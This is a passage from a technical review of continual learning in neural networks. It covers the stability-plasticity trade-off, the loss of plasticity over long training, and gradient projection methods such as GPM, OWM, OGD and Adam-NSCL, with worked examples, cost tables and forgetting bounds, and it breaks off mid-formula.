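Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2023), in *Keep Moving*, tested whether blocking harmless changes explains the loss of plasticity. They examined the activations entering an old task's output head, whose weights stay frozen. The head's weight vectors, one per class, span a subspace called the readout range. Activation changes within that range can alter the old outputs, while changes orthogonal to it, in the nullspace, leave them the same. For the earlier head with weights (1, 0), moving an activation from (1, 0) to (1, 0.8) would leave the output at 1.

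The first experiment compared EWC, SI, LwF, GEM and replay on a convolutional network. The network learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then ten tasks of ten classes each from CIFAR-100, with a separate head for every task. The experiment varied the strength of each method and measured stability as final accuracy on the first task and plasticity as accuracy on the last.

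All five methods could make the first task stable. EWC and SI lost plasticity as protection increased, SI more than EWC, and LwF lost some when stability was very high. GEM and replay lost none, even at very high stability. The three methods that lost plasticity also limited changes in the first task's activations, in both the range and the nullspace, while GEM and replay allowed changes in both.

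The pattern fits the idea that penalties restrict too much, but it is only a correlation. GEM and replay also had access to old data. The largest replay buffer held 60,000 images, over half of the training images in the sequence. Old examples show which parts of the readout range the old task uses, so these methods can make safe changes even within that range.

Anthes and colleagues then controlled the two kinds of change directly, in a linear network with one hidden layer of just 11 units. It learned to classify the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, with a separate head for each task. During the second task, they replaced each update ΔW to the hidden layer with

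(αCCᵀ + βNNᵀ)ΔW

The columns of C are orthogonal unit vectors that span the range of the first head, and the columns of N span its nullspace. Setting α = β = 1 gives ordinary training, and setting both to 0 freezes the hidden layer.

With α = 0 and β = 1, the first task was about as stable as with a frozen hidden layer, and the network lost no plasticity compared with ordinary training. Reducing β as well made the second task harder to learn without making the first more stable. In the same network, EWC increased stability but reduced plasticity.

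This is good evidence that restricting updates too much can cause a trade-off that a better update rule removes. However, the task sequence was short. The first head had five classes, so it used at most 5 of the 11 hidden directions and left at least 6 for the second task's five classes. After two such tasks, as few as one direction might remain.

This method also projects against the hidden-layer directions that the old head uses, whereas gradient projection projects against old inputs. For an old input x and an old head with weights R, an update to the hidden layer changes the output by RΔWx. Anthes and colleagues make RΔW zero, which preserves the old output for every input, including test data. Gradient projection makes ΔWx zero for old inputs, which preserves the hidden activations whether or not the head uses them. Each rule allows some updates that the other blocks. Anthes and colleagues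 argue that methods based on old activations may protect too much, because those activations also contain information that the old task doesn't need. The linear experiment therefore does not show that projecting against old inputs would leave plasticity intact.

In a deep nonlinear network, safe changes to earlier layers can no longer be identified from the old head's weights. Even with three linear hidden layers, changing all of them adds seven terms to the old output, some of which are products of changes to different layers. Anthes and colleagues therefore estimated the directions that matter for the old task from the gradients of its loss at every layer, and kept enough of them to explain 99.9% of the gradients' variance.

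The test used a narrow convolutional network that learned two tasks of five CIFAR-10 classes each. Removing the old-gradient directions from the updates kept the first task almost completely stable and slightly reduced plasticity. Also restricting the remaining directions reduced plasticity far more. The method achieved better stability and plasticity than EWC.

The result is a useful diagnosis, but it doesn't demonstrate continual learning without old data. The safe directions change as the network trains, so Anthes and colleagues re-estimated them every 200 steps with 20 passes over the old task's training data. This meant processing 500,000 old images for every 12,800 new ones. The experiment also had only two tasks, so it doesn't show whether the small loss of plasticity would grow over a longer sequence.

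Some evidence from transformers, the networks behind large language models, suggests that stability and plasticity are not simple opposites. *Stability Does Not Mirror Plasticity* (2026) trained different kinds of layers separately and found that a layer type that learned new facts less well did not necessarily retain old ones better.

### Loss of plasticity after long training

Networks can also lose plasticity after long training, but this is separate from the trade-off because it happens even when nothing protects old tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of photograph apart. The tasks did not get harder, but accuracy on new ones fell from as much as 88% early on to about the same as or lower than that of a simple linear network by the 2,000th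 task. They prevented the decline by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values.

Research from 2026 suggests several causes. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026), accuracy on a similar task sequence fell from 81.8% to 54.9% by tasks 451 to 500, barely better than guessing. By then, 90% of the units in the last hidden layer were dead, meaning they no longer responded to inputs. Changing the activation function, which determines how a unit responds, prevented the decline. But dead units don't fully explain the problem, because a network trained with smaller steps lost no plasticity with nearly half of that layer dead.

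In *SingularClip*, Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026) identify another cause of plasticity loss. Long training makes the singular values of weight matrices increasingly uneven, which weakens the error signal in directions that a new task may need. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that before networks begin to fail, the loss landscape at the start of a new task becomes nearly flat in most directions.

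Making a model larger delays plasticity loss but may not prevent it. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, and regularly tested how efficiently a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually got worse at it, though the effect was fairly small. Doubling a model's size delayed the onset by a factor of about 1.8. Three smaller models showed a similar decline when trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt task changes can't be the only cause.

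Gradient projection does not address any of this, because it only removes part of an update and so can't revive a dead unit whose gradient is already zero. The remedies can also conflict with projection, since resetting units or evening out singular values may change weights in the directions that old tasks depend on. *FIRE* (Han, Park et al., 2026) replaces each weight matrix with the nearest one with orthogonal columns of length 1, but it assumes that the old data remain available. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), restoring a language model's output layer to its original state after long training on medical text brought back the model's ability to learn. This was only a diagnostic test, and the paper leaves open how to keep what the model learned during that training.

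## How does projecting out the old-input subspace work?

Gradient projection computes the gradient's projection onto the old-input subspace, subtracts it from the gradient, and updates the weights with what remains. The update therefore lies in the free subspace, which contains the directions orthogonal to the old inputs. Some papers describe the same operation as projecting the gradient onto the free subspace.

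### Why the subtraction protects old outputs

Let G be the gradient of the new task's loss with respect to a layer's weights W, with one row per output unit and one column per input. The columns of M are orthogonal directions of length 1 that span the old-input subspace. A projected step changes the weights by

ΔW = −η(G − GMMᵀ)

Each row of G has as many entries as a layer input, and GMMᵀ contains the projection of every row onto the old-input subspace. An old input x already lies in that subspace, so projecting it has no effect and MMᵀx = x. The step therefore changes the layer's output on x by

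ΔWx = −η(Gx − GMMᵀx) = −η(Gx − Gx) = 0

This holds for any new task and any step size. If the stored directions capture x only approximately, they leave a remainder r = x − MMᵀx, and the output on x changes by −ηGr.

In a deep network, projection must also keep each layer's inputs on old data from changing, since those inputs depend on the layers before it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) prove that it does in *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, provided every layer follows the projection rule exactly. The first layer's inputs are the raw data, which training can't change. A projected step leaves that layer's outputs on old data the same, so the next layer receives the same old inputs as before. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output. Because no layer's old inputs have changed, the stored directions are still correct for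 the next step.

After the subtraction, a small enough step still reduces the new task's loss, because the dot product of the original gradient and the remainder equals the remainder's squared length. This squared length is positive unless the remainder is zero in every layer, in which case learning stops.

### One protected step

In the running example, the weights are (1, 0), the old input is (1, 0) with target 1, and the new input is (0.6, 0.8) with target 0. The gradient for the new input is (0.36, 0.48), and the step size is again 1.

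- The gradient's projection onto the old input is (0.36, 0), and subtracting that leaves (0, 0.48).
- The step gives the weights (1, −0.48).
- The old output is still 1, and the new output is 0.6 − 0.384 = 0.216.

A second projected step brings the new output to about 0.078, and further steps take it towards 0 as the weights approach (1, −0.75). Plain gradient descent reached 0 in one step but lowered the old output to 0.64. Protecting the old output makes learning slower here and requires a weight change of length 0.75 instead of 0.6, but the unit can still fit both tasks exactly.

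The slowdown depends on how much of the new input lies outside the old-input subspace. If x′⊥ is that part of the new input, each step multiplies the new error by 1 − η‖x′⊥‖². In the example this factor is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, so three steps reduce the error to less than a tenth of its initial value. For the nearly parallel input (0.96, 0.28), the factor is about 0.92 and the same reduction takes 29 steps. A larger step size can make up for this in the small example, but with many inputs, the one with the longest x′⊥ limits the step size.

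*TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes two extreme cases. If the new inputs are orthogonal to the old ones, the subtraction removes nothing and the layer learns the new task at full speed. If the new task has the same inputs with their signs reversed and the same labels, the whole gradient lies in the old-input subspace and the layer can't learn the new task at all. The paper uses the second case to argue that projection can hurt learning when tasks are strongly related. For a single linear layer, though, the two tasks conflict, because weights that output 1 for (1, 0) must output −1 for (−1, 0). No update rule could fit both tasks.

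### Gradient Projection Memory

The subtraction requires a set of directions for M, and in practice the method has to find them without keeping the old data. Gradient Projection Memory (GPM), the method of Saha and colleagues, does this once at the end of each task:

1. Train the network on the first task without any restriction.
2. Pass a small random sample of the task's training examples through the trained network. For each layer, put the resulting layer inputs side by side as the columns of a matrix R.
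3. Compute the singular value decomposition of R. Store the smallest number of leading directions that reaches the energy threshold as the columns of M, and discard the data.
4. During the next task, compute each layer's gradient G as usual, and subtract GMMᵀ before updating the weights.
5. After that task, build a new R from its data and subtract the part that M already covers, which leaves R̂ = R − MMᵀR. Add the leading directions of R̂ to M until the old and new directions together reach the energy threshold for R.
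6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for every later task.

Step 5 subtracts the part that M already covers, so every added direction is orthogonal to those in M and the method never stores the same direction twice. Suppose a layer has three inputs, M contains only (1, 0, 0), and the new task's sample contains one layer input, (3, 1, 0). Its squared length is 10, and the stored direction captures 9 of that, or 90%. GPM adds (0, 1, 0) if the threshold is 0.95, but adds nothing if it is 0.9. In the second case, later tasks can change the layer's output on (3, 1, 0) through the input's second component.

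The energy threshold sets the balance between stability and plasticity, since a higher threshold stores more directions and leaves less room for new learning. Saha and colleagues used values between 0.95 and 1. For ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, they started at 0.970 and raised the threshold by 0.003 with each task, up to 0.997. They also measured ΔWx on old layer inputs and found that its values clustered more tightly around zero as the threshold rose.

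A threshold of 0.95 refers to squared length, so the unprotected part of an input can have about 22% of the input's length, since √0.05 is about 0.22. Some inputs may be covered less well, because the threshold applies to the sample as a whole. How far old outputs change also depends on how far training moves the weights along the unprotected directions, so the threshold does not limit that change to 5%.

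The sample size also limits how many directions each task can add. Saha and colleagues used 300 images per task for handwritten digits, 125 for CIFAR-100 and 100 for their other two main benchmarks. In a fully connected layer, where every unit receives the whole layer input, each image contributes one column to R, so 125 images can add at most 125 directions, whatever the threshold. In the last protected layer of the CIFAR-100 network, which has 2,048 inputs, each task added between 93 and 113. A larger sample would probably have added more, since these counts are close to the limit, so the energy captured in the sample may overstate how well the full task is protected.

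The memory usually grows more slowly as tasks accumulate, because the stored directions already cover part of each new task's inputs. On ten tasks of digits with shuffled pixels, the first task added 81 directions to the first layer's memory and the tenth added 31. After all ten tasks, that memory held 543 of 784 possible directions. The second layer has only 100 inputs, and its memory was full after six tasks. After that, projection removed the layer's entire gradient, so its weights stopped changing.

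In a single-head network, GPM applies the same rule to the output head as to the other layers. In a multi-head network, each task's head trains without restriction, because later tasks use their own heads and don't change the earlier ones.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer applies its filters to image patches. The numbers in a patch form a vector, and a filter's output at that position is the dot product of this vector with the filter's weights. Convolution is therefore the same as passing each patch separately through one linear layer, so GPM puts the patch vectors in the columns of R and otherwise proceeds as before.

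The filters in the first layer of the CIFAR-100 network, for example, cover 4 × 4 pixels in three colour channels, so each patch has 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 numbers. If the filter moves one pixel at a time without going past the edges, a 32 × 32 image contains 29 × 29 = 841 patches. A sample of 125 images then gives over 100,000 columns, but they can span at most 48 dimensions. The first task needed only 7 directions to reach the threshold of 0.970, presumably because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. All ten tasks together needed 22.

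Papers often store convolutional weights with inputs along the rows and filters along the columns. The projected gradient is then G − MMᵀG instead of G − GMMᵀ. Either way, the projection must act on the input side of the matrix. Projecting on the other side would restrict which combinations of output units can change, and would generally not protect the old outputs.

### Orthogonal weights modification

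GPM was not the first method to protect the span of old layer inputs. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, introduced orthogonal weights modification (OWM), which stores a single matrix P for each layer and replaces the gradient G with GP. If the columns of A are the old layer inputs, then

P = I − A(AᵀA + αI)⁻¹Aᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, and α is a small positive constant that ensures the inverse exists. If α were zero and the old inputs were linearly independent, A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ would equal the MMᵀ of an exact GPM memory, and the two methods would make the same update.

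With a positive α, OWM weakens the gradient along old directions without removing it completely. If s is the part of the old inputs' total squared length that lies along one of their main directions, called the energy of that direction, P multiplies the gradient there by α/(s + α), so protection increases gradually with s. The two vectors (3.4, 3.8) and (4.6, 2.2) from the earlier example have energies of 50 and 2 along their main directions. With α = 1, OWM keeps about 2% of the gradient along the dominant direction and 33% along the weaker one. GPM has a sharp cut-off instead, and with a threshold of 0.95 it would remove the gradient along the dominant direction entirely and leave it unchanged along the weaker one.

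OWM never has to store A. After each task, it updates P with the average layer input x̄ of one batch at a time:

k = Px̄ / (1 + x̄ᵀPx̄), then P ← P − kx̄ᵀP

This is the recursive least-squares algorithm, a standard way to update a fit as new data arrive. The recursion starts from I/α, so its P is larger than the one in the formula above by a constant factor, and adjusting the step size can compensate for this. Wang and colleagues argue that approximation errors accumulate as OWM updates P. But in exact arithmetic, the recursion and the direct formula give the same matrix for the same vectors, apart from the constant factor, so any accumulated error must come from rounding.

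OWM's use of batch averages is a clearer weakness. If a batch contains the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0), so that batch protects only the horizontal direction. A later step along (0, 1) would raise the output on the first input and lower it on the second. The averages of many batches will usually cover more directions, but averaging reduces the energy along directions in which the inputs differ, and OWM protects low-energy directions less. *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) also identifies a problem in OWM's derivation and proposes a correction that improved accuracy.

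P has as many rows and columns as the layer has inputs, so its size doesn't depend on the number of tasks. Zeng and colleagues say the amount of computation is proportional to the number of units times the square of the number of inputs per unit. They measure a layer's remaining capacity by the rank of P, which, when α is zero, is the number of independent directions still open to updates.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

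*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method, OGD, that protects the network's final outputs directly. OGD treats all the weights as one long vector w. For an old example x, the gradient ∇f(x; w) of an output f shows which small weight changes would affect that output most. A small change orthogonal to this gradient leaves the output the same to a first approximation. After each task, OGD makes these gradients orthogonal to one another and stores them. When training on a new task, it subtracts from each new gradient its projection onto each stored one.

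OGD uses gradients of the network's outputs rather than of the loss. Once the network has learned the old task, the loss gradient nearly vanishes and contains little information about which weight changes would harm performance on that task.

Protecting every output would require one gradient per class for every old example. Farajtabar and colleagues reduce this to one per example by storing only the gradient for the correct class's score, and keep 200 examples per task. This version worked slightly better than the alternatives they tried, but it leaves the scores of wrong classes unprotected. If the correct class scores 2 and another scores 1, later training can raise the other score to 3 and change the prediction without violating the constraint.

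OGD's protection also holds only near the old weights. For example, a network with one unit in each of two layers outputs v × w × x. With v = w = x = 1, the output is 1 and its gradient with respect to (w, v) is (1, 1). Increasing w and decreasing v by the same amount s is orthogonal to this gradient, but it changes the output to (1 + s)(1 − s) = 1 − s², which is 0.99 for s = 0.1 and 0.75 for s = 0.5.

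Farajtabar and colleagues found that OGD therefore needs a small step size, and used 0.001. Small steps don't remove the problem, because five steps of 0.1 in the same direction do as much damage here as one step of 0.5. *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that OGD exactly protects the stored examples, but only for networks whose outputs are linear in the weights. GPM has no such limit on step size because a layer's output, before any nonlinear unit, is always linear in that layer's weights.

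The main practical drawback of OGD is the memory it needs, because each stored gradient has as many numbers as the network has weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that memory and computation per update grow with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing the gradients of all old examples prohibitive in deep learning.

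### Adam-NSCL

Wang and colleagues return to protecting layer inputs, but they look for the free directions first. Their method, Adam-NSCL, keeps one matrix per layer:

C = (1/n) × (x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)

The matrix C = (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ, summed over all n old layer inputs xᵢ, is called the uncentred covariance because it is calculated without subtracting the inputs' mean. After each task, the method combines the old matrix with the new task's matrix in a weighted average, which gives exactly the matrix it would have calculated from all the inputs together. For any direction v, vᵀCv is the average squared dot product between v and the old inputs. It is zero only if v is orthogonal to all of them, so the free subspace can be found from C alone.

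Real layer inputs rarely leave any direction completely unused. Adam-NSCL therefore computes the singular value decomposition of C and treats a direction as free if its singular value is at most a times the smallest one, where a is a constant set to 10 or 30 in the main experiments. If U contains the free directions as its columns, the method replaces each update D with DUUᵀ. A larger a gives new tasks more directions to use but protects old tasks less.

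This rule and GPM's energy threshold can protect very different directions. Suppose four directions have singular values of 1,000, 5, 1 and 0.001 in C. These values are proportional to energy, so the first direction accounts for 99.4% of the energy. A threshold of 0.99 would protect only that direction and free the other three. With a = 10, Adam-NSCL would free only the direction with a value of 0.001. How much Adam-NSCL protects therefore depends heavily on the smallest singular value, which may be mostly noise.

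Wang and colleagues measured how much of the old inputs' energy lay in the free directions. In a pretrained ResNet-18 with a = 50, it was below 5% in every layer, which corresponds to an energy threshold of at least 0.95. A little of that energy remains in the free directions, so *LibContinual* (2025), a software library for comparing continual learning methods, is not quite right to describe Adam-NSCL as strictly avoiding interference.

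The "Adam" in Adam-NSCL is a popular optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. These adjustments can turn a projected gradient back towards the old inputs, so Adam-NSCL projects Adam's full update instead. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) achieves a similar effect without projecting every step. For each new task, it fixes a set of low-energy directions and trains only the coefficients that combine them, so the weight change stays within those directions.

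### Storage and computing cost

The table shows how many numbers each method would store after ten tasks on the network from the shuffled-digit experiment. The network has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and ten outputs, with 89,400 weights. The counts are calculated from the layer sizes, the number of directions reported for GPM, and 200 gradients per task for OGD.

| Method | What it stores | Numbers stored | What it protects |
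|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | Main directions of old layer inputs | 0.44 million | Layer outputs, for the part of each old input within the stored directions |
| OWM | One projector per layer | 0.63 million | Layer outputs on batch averages, approximately |
| OGD | Output gradients over all weights | 179 million | Correct-class scores on stored examples, for small weight changes |
| Adam-NSCL | One covariance matrix per layer | 0.63 million | Layer outputs, except along the lowest-energy directions |

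GPM needs about 400 times less memory than OGD, as Saha and colleagues also report, but its memory is still about five times the size of the network. The GPM figure could reach at most 0.63 million, if every layer filled up, whereas OGD's storage keeps growing with every task.

Storage can also be large in convolutional networks. A layer with 512 input channels, 512 filters and a filter size of 3 × 3 has 2.4 million weights. Each input patch has 4,608 numbers, so a full projector or covariance matrix has 21 million entries. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same kind of subtraction to pretrained image models, but builds the stored directions from a compressed running summary of the gradients, so it doesn't need to collect layer inputs.

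GPM can calculate MMᵀ once before each task, so the time a projection takes doesn't grow with the number of old tasks. Training on all ten digit tasks took 245 seconds with GPM, 396 with OWM and 1,658 with OGD on the same graphics processor. On CIFAR-100, GPM took 770 seconds and OWM 1,856. Finding the new directions took 0.2% of GPM's training time on the digits and 3% on CIFAR-100. That share rose to 30% on a 20-task benchmark of larger photographs because the network made only ten passes over each task's data.

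### Why the rule is stricter than necessary

In a single linear layer, a weight change ΔW preserves the old outputs exactly if and only if ΔWx = 0 for every old input x, so the projection rule is no stricter than necessary. In a deep network, applying this condition at every layer is sufficient but not necessary, because it preserves every layer's output when only the final output matters.

In the tiny network with output v × w × x, doubling w and halving v leaves the output the same for every x. GPM rules out this change because the old example already spans the only input direction in each layer. OGD allows some changes of this kind because its constraint applies to the whole network, so a change in one layer can compensate for a change in another.

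GPM's layer-by-layer rule restricts weight changes much more than OGD does. Each direction that GPM stores for a layer blocks one direction of change for every output unit in that layer. After the first digit task, GPM had stored 81, 60 and 41 directions for the three layers, which have 100, 100 and 10 output units. That blocks 14,510 of the network's 89,400 dimensions of weight change, or about 16%. OGD blocks at most 200 dimensions after one task, or 0.2%. The extra restrictions give GPM protection that doesn't depend on weight changes being small, and let it cover inputs beyond a few stored examples.

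Even the final outputs don't always have to stay the same. If the unit in the running example counted any output above 0.5 as a 1, the plain gradient step would have done no harm, because the old output of 0.64 would still give the right answer. Strict projection also rules out any further improvement on old tasks, as Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) point out in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*. If an old output is 0.9 and should be 1, projection blocks a step that would raise it as well as one that would lower it.

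Gradient episodic memory (GEM), described earlier, has a looser rule. Its simplified version, A-GEM, calculates the average loss gradient g_old on a sample of stored old examples. If the new gradient g has a negative dot product with g_old, A-GEM replaces it with

g − (g · g_old / ‖g_old‖²) g_old

Otherwise it leaves g unchanged. This removes at most one direction from each step and allows changes that improve old tasks, but the method has to store old examples.

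A-GEM can also miss damage that strict projection would prevent. In the running example, the unit fits the old input perfectly, so g_old is zero and A-GEM leaves the plain gradient step unchanged. With a step size of 1, the old output falls to 0.64, and training then stops because the new output is already correct. Smaller steps would limit the damage, since g_old becomes nonzero as soon as the old output moves, and A-GEM can then use it to correct later steps.

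## What is proved about forgetting under projection?

Projection provably prevents all forgetting on any old input that the stored directions cover completely. In practice the directions cover inputs only partly, so the guarantee becomes a bound on forgetting that depends on how far the weights move. Most of the theory concerns stability alone, though one result on very wide networks also gives conditions under which a new task remains learnable.

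### The exact case

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (Belieni, Erthal et al., 2026) proves the exact result for a wide range of architectures. The paper uses projection for unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data from a language model, without disturbing earlier deletions. The theorem also applies to continual learning, because it doesn't depend on what the protected outputs mean.

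Take an old example z and the network as it stood at the end of z's task. The theorem has three conditions:

- At every layer, the layer input that z produces lies in the stored subspace.
- The method never drops a stored direction, and every later weight change ΔW in a layer satisfies ΔWv = 0 for each direction v stored for that layer.
- Nothing else that affects the output on z changes.

The output on z then stays exactly the same, after any number of tasks and with steps of any size.

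The proof applies the layer-by-layer argument described earlier to every operation in the network. Suppose every value computed so far for z is unchanged. If the next operation is a fixed function, such as an activation function, it returns the same result. If it multiplies its input x by a weight matrix, the matrix is now W + ΔW, where ΔW is the sum of all later changes. Since x lies in the stored subspace, ΔWx = 0 and the result is still Wx. By induction from the raw input, every value up to the final output is unchanged.

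The third condition rules out a lot of ordinary training, such as updating biases without projection. A bias is a number that a unit adds to its weighted sum. It acts like a weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so old and new examples always overlap there. If the unit in the running example had a bias trained without projection, one step would lower the bias by 0.6. The old output would fall from 1 to 0.4, even if the weight update were projected. Freezing the biases avoids this, as does appending the constant 1 to every layer input before finding the stored directions, because the projection then covers the bias too.

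Several other parts of a network need the same care:

- Normalisation layers rescale activations with learned factors, and batch normalisation also keeps running averages of their mean and variance. Both must stay fixed, although the averages change without any gradient.
- Embeddings, the vectors that a language model looks up for each piece of text, must stay fixed.
- Old output heads must stay fixed in a multi-head network, while a shared head must follow the projection rule.
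- If two parts of a network share a weight matrix, the change must have no effect on the old inputs to either part.

The optimiser must also leave the projected update orthogonal to the old inputs. Saha and colleagues meet most of these conditions. They use networks without biases, learn the batch normalisation parameters on the first task, and reuse them for later tasks. Belieni and colleagues' own experiments, which train embeddings and normalisation factors without projection, don't meet all the conditions.

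### When the stored directions miss part of an input

A projected weight change acts only on r, the part of an old input x that lies outside the stored subspace, so

‖ΔWx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ × ‖r‖

Here ‖ΔW‖ is the most that ΔW can stretch a vector of length 1. The bound is small if the weights barely move or if the stored directions cover x well.

The energy threshold determines the typical size of r, which is about 22% of the input's length at a threshold of 0.95 and 10% at 0.99 (both as root mean squares). Reducing r to 1% would require a threshold of 0.9999.

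Suppose two old inputs are (3.4, 3.8) and (4.6, 2.2), each about 5.1 long. Storing only their main direction, (0.8, 0.6), leaves each with a residual of length 1, about 20% of the input's length. If later training moves a unit's weights by 0.5 along the free direction, (−0.6, 0.8), the unit's output rises by 0.5 on the first input and falls by 0.5 on the second.

A high average can also include inputs with no protection. Suppose 100 old inputs all have length 1, with 99 along one direction and the last orthogonal to them. Storing the common direction captures exactly 99% of the energy, so a threshold of 0.99 would leave the last input unprotected. A network could therefore forget a rare kind of example even at a high threshold.

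*Learning in the Null Space* bounds the output change on each old input individually. The method treats a direction as free if its singular value is at most ε₁ times S, where S is the square root of the old inputs' total squared length. The output on any old input then changes by at most ε₁ × S × ‖ΔW‖. This bound weakens as inputs accumulate. For 10,000 inputs of length 1, S is 100, so with ε₁ = 0.01 the bound equals ‖ΔW‖, no better than the bound for an unprotected update of the same size. The paper suggests using weight decay to keep the update small, but weight decay doesn't enforce a limit on its size.

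If the correct class's score is at least m higher than every other class's score, the prediction can't change until the score vector moves by at least m/√2.

### How errors build up

In a deep network, an error in one layer changes the input to the next. Let e be the size of the change in an old example's input to some layer. For activation functions that never enlarge differences, such as the common one that replaces negative values with zero, the change in the next layer's input is at most

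g × e + d

where g is the most that the layer's new weights can stretch a vector, and d = ‖ΔW‖ × ‖r‖ is the error that the layer adds itself. If every layer adds 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 0.04 for g = 0.8, 0.10 for g = 1 and 1.13 for g = 1.5.

*SCALE* (2025), on continual learning in enlarged language models, derives a similar upper bound on forgetting. The bound is zero if every layer preserves its original function, and grows exponentially as fewer of the lower layers do so. The paper concludes that forgetting itself grows exponentially, but proves this only for the bound.

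Real errors need not come close to these worst cases, but they aren't random either. Peng and colleagues found that updates in plain training align with sensitive directions, which makes forgetting roughly a thousand times worse than random weight changes of the same size would. Their theory attributes the alignment partly to the layer inputs and partly to the backpropagated error signals. Projecting against old inputs reduces only the part due to the inputs, so the small output changes that imperfect projection leaves can still point in directions that later layers amplify.

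A second proposed projection, backGP, also keeps updates orthogonal to the old task's gradients with respect to each layer's outputs. Adding it to existing projection methods reduced forgetting by 8.1% on average and improved final performance by 5.9%. If the original projection were exact, there would be no output changes for later layers to amplify, and backGP would be unnecessary.

Errors also build up over tasks, because the old output depends on the sum of all weight changes since the old task. If these changes shift the output in the same direction each time, the error grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Once the old examples' hidden inputs have moved, the stored directions match only their earlier positions, and the method can't recompute those directions without the old data. Belieni and colleagues point out that projection also can't reverse the drift.

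### Inputs that the method never sampled

The exact theorem also covers any test input whose layer inputs lie in the stored subspace at every layer. Meeting this condition only at the first layer is not enough. Suppose the first layer maps an old input a to (1, −1), and the activation function replaces negative values with zero, so the second layer receives (1, 0). The input −a lies on the same line as a, so projection also protects the first layer's output on −a. But the second layer then receives (0, 1), which is orthogonal to the stored direction (1, 0), so later training can freely change the output on −a.

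The linear model of Lin and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Its inputs are random in every direction, so n training examples span only n of the p dimensions, and most of a new input from the same task lies outside that span. We can extend their calculation to strict projection. With q = n/p below ½, no noise and a large p, the expected forgetting after two tasks is

F = q(‖w₂‖² − 2w₁ · w₂) + (q² / (1 − 2q)) × ‖w₂ − w₁‖²

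where w₁ and w₂ are again the tasks' ideal weights. Suppose q is 0.25 and the ideal weights are orthogonal, with length 1. Projection keeps the output on every old training example exactly the same, yet F is 0.5, compared with 0.31 for plain training. The error on the new task is also higher, at 1.25 compared with 0.94.

Projection does worse here because the weights have to move further in the free directions to fit the new examples, and most of an old test input lies in those directions. To protect test accuracy, projection depends on inputs being concentrated enough that a modest number of directions can cover most of an unseen input. Real layer inputs are usually much more concentrated than the ones here.

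### Very wide networks

Bennani and colleagues study OGD, which projects against stored output gradients, in networks so wide that training barely changes those gradients. Near the initial weights w₀, the output of such a network is approximately

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + φ(x) · (w − w₀), where φ(x) = ∇f(x; w₀)

The network therefore behaves like a linear model with φ(x) as its input. The dot product k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′), called the neural tangent kernel, measures how strongly a training step on x′ affects the output on x. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays constant throughout training.

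Under OGD, only the part of φ(x) orthogonal to the stored gradients matters. Let k̃ be the kernel computed from these remainders, X the new task's examples, and ỹ their targets minus the network's current outputs. Bennani and colleagues prove that training on the new task leads to

f_new(x) = f_old(x) + k̃(x, X) (k̃(X, X) + λI)⁻¹ ỹ

where λ is the strength of a penalty on weight changes. If OGD has stored the gradient for x, nothing remains of φ(x) after projection. Then k̃(x, X) is zero, and f_new(x) = f_old(x). This is their no-forgetting theorem, and it holds for any number of later tasks. With enough memory for every old training example, the training error on old tasks never changes.

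The theorem doesn't cover test examples, so Bennani and colleagues also derive an upper bound on test error. For plain training, the bound on an old task contains a term for forgetting, which is absent for OGD. They conclude that OGD has the tighter bound, but this doesn't follow in general, because projection can increase another term. For each task with n examples, that term is

√(tr(K̃) × ỹᵀ(K̃ + λI)⁻¹ỹ) / n

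where K̃ = k̃(X, X) and tr(K̃) is the sum of its diagonal. Suppose a task has two examples with orthogonal gradients of length 1, the network's error on each is 1, and λ is negligible. The term is then 1. If projection removes 99% of the second gradient's squared length, the term rises to about 5.

Practical networks have finite width, so their gradients change and the stored gradients become outdated. To measure the effect, Bennani and colleagues created OGD+, which keeps old examples and recomputes their gradients after every task. The table shows average forgetting in percentage points.

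| Benchmark | Weights per training example | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with shuffled pixels | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB-200 (photographs of birds) | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing the gradients helped a lot on the two digit benchmarks, where the networks had few weights relative to the data. It made no clear difference on the other two, which suggests that the kernel changed little there. Forgetting on those two was still between 13 and 22 points, so a changing kernel can't be the main cause. The theorem covers only stored examples, and this version of OGD protects only the correct class's score. Much of the remaining forgetting may therefore come from unstored examples and rising scores for wrong classes.

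### How forgetting depends on overlap

Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, extend this theory to limited memory. They measure forgetting as the sum of squared changes in the old outputs. For plain training on one new task, it is at most

σ₁² × cos²θ × ‖Δw‖²

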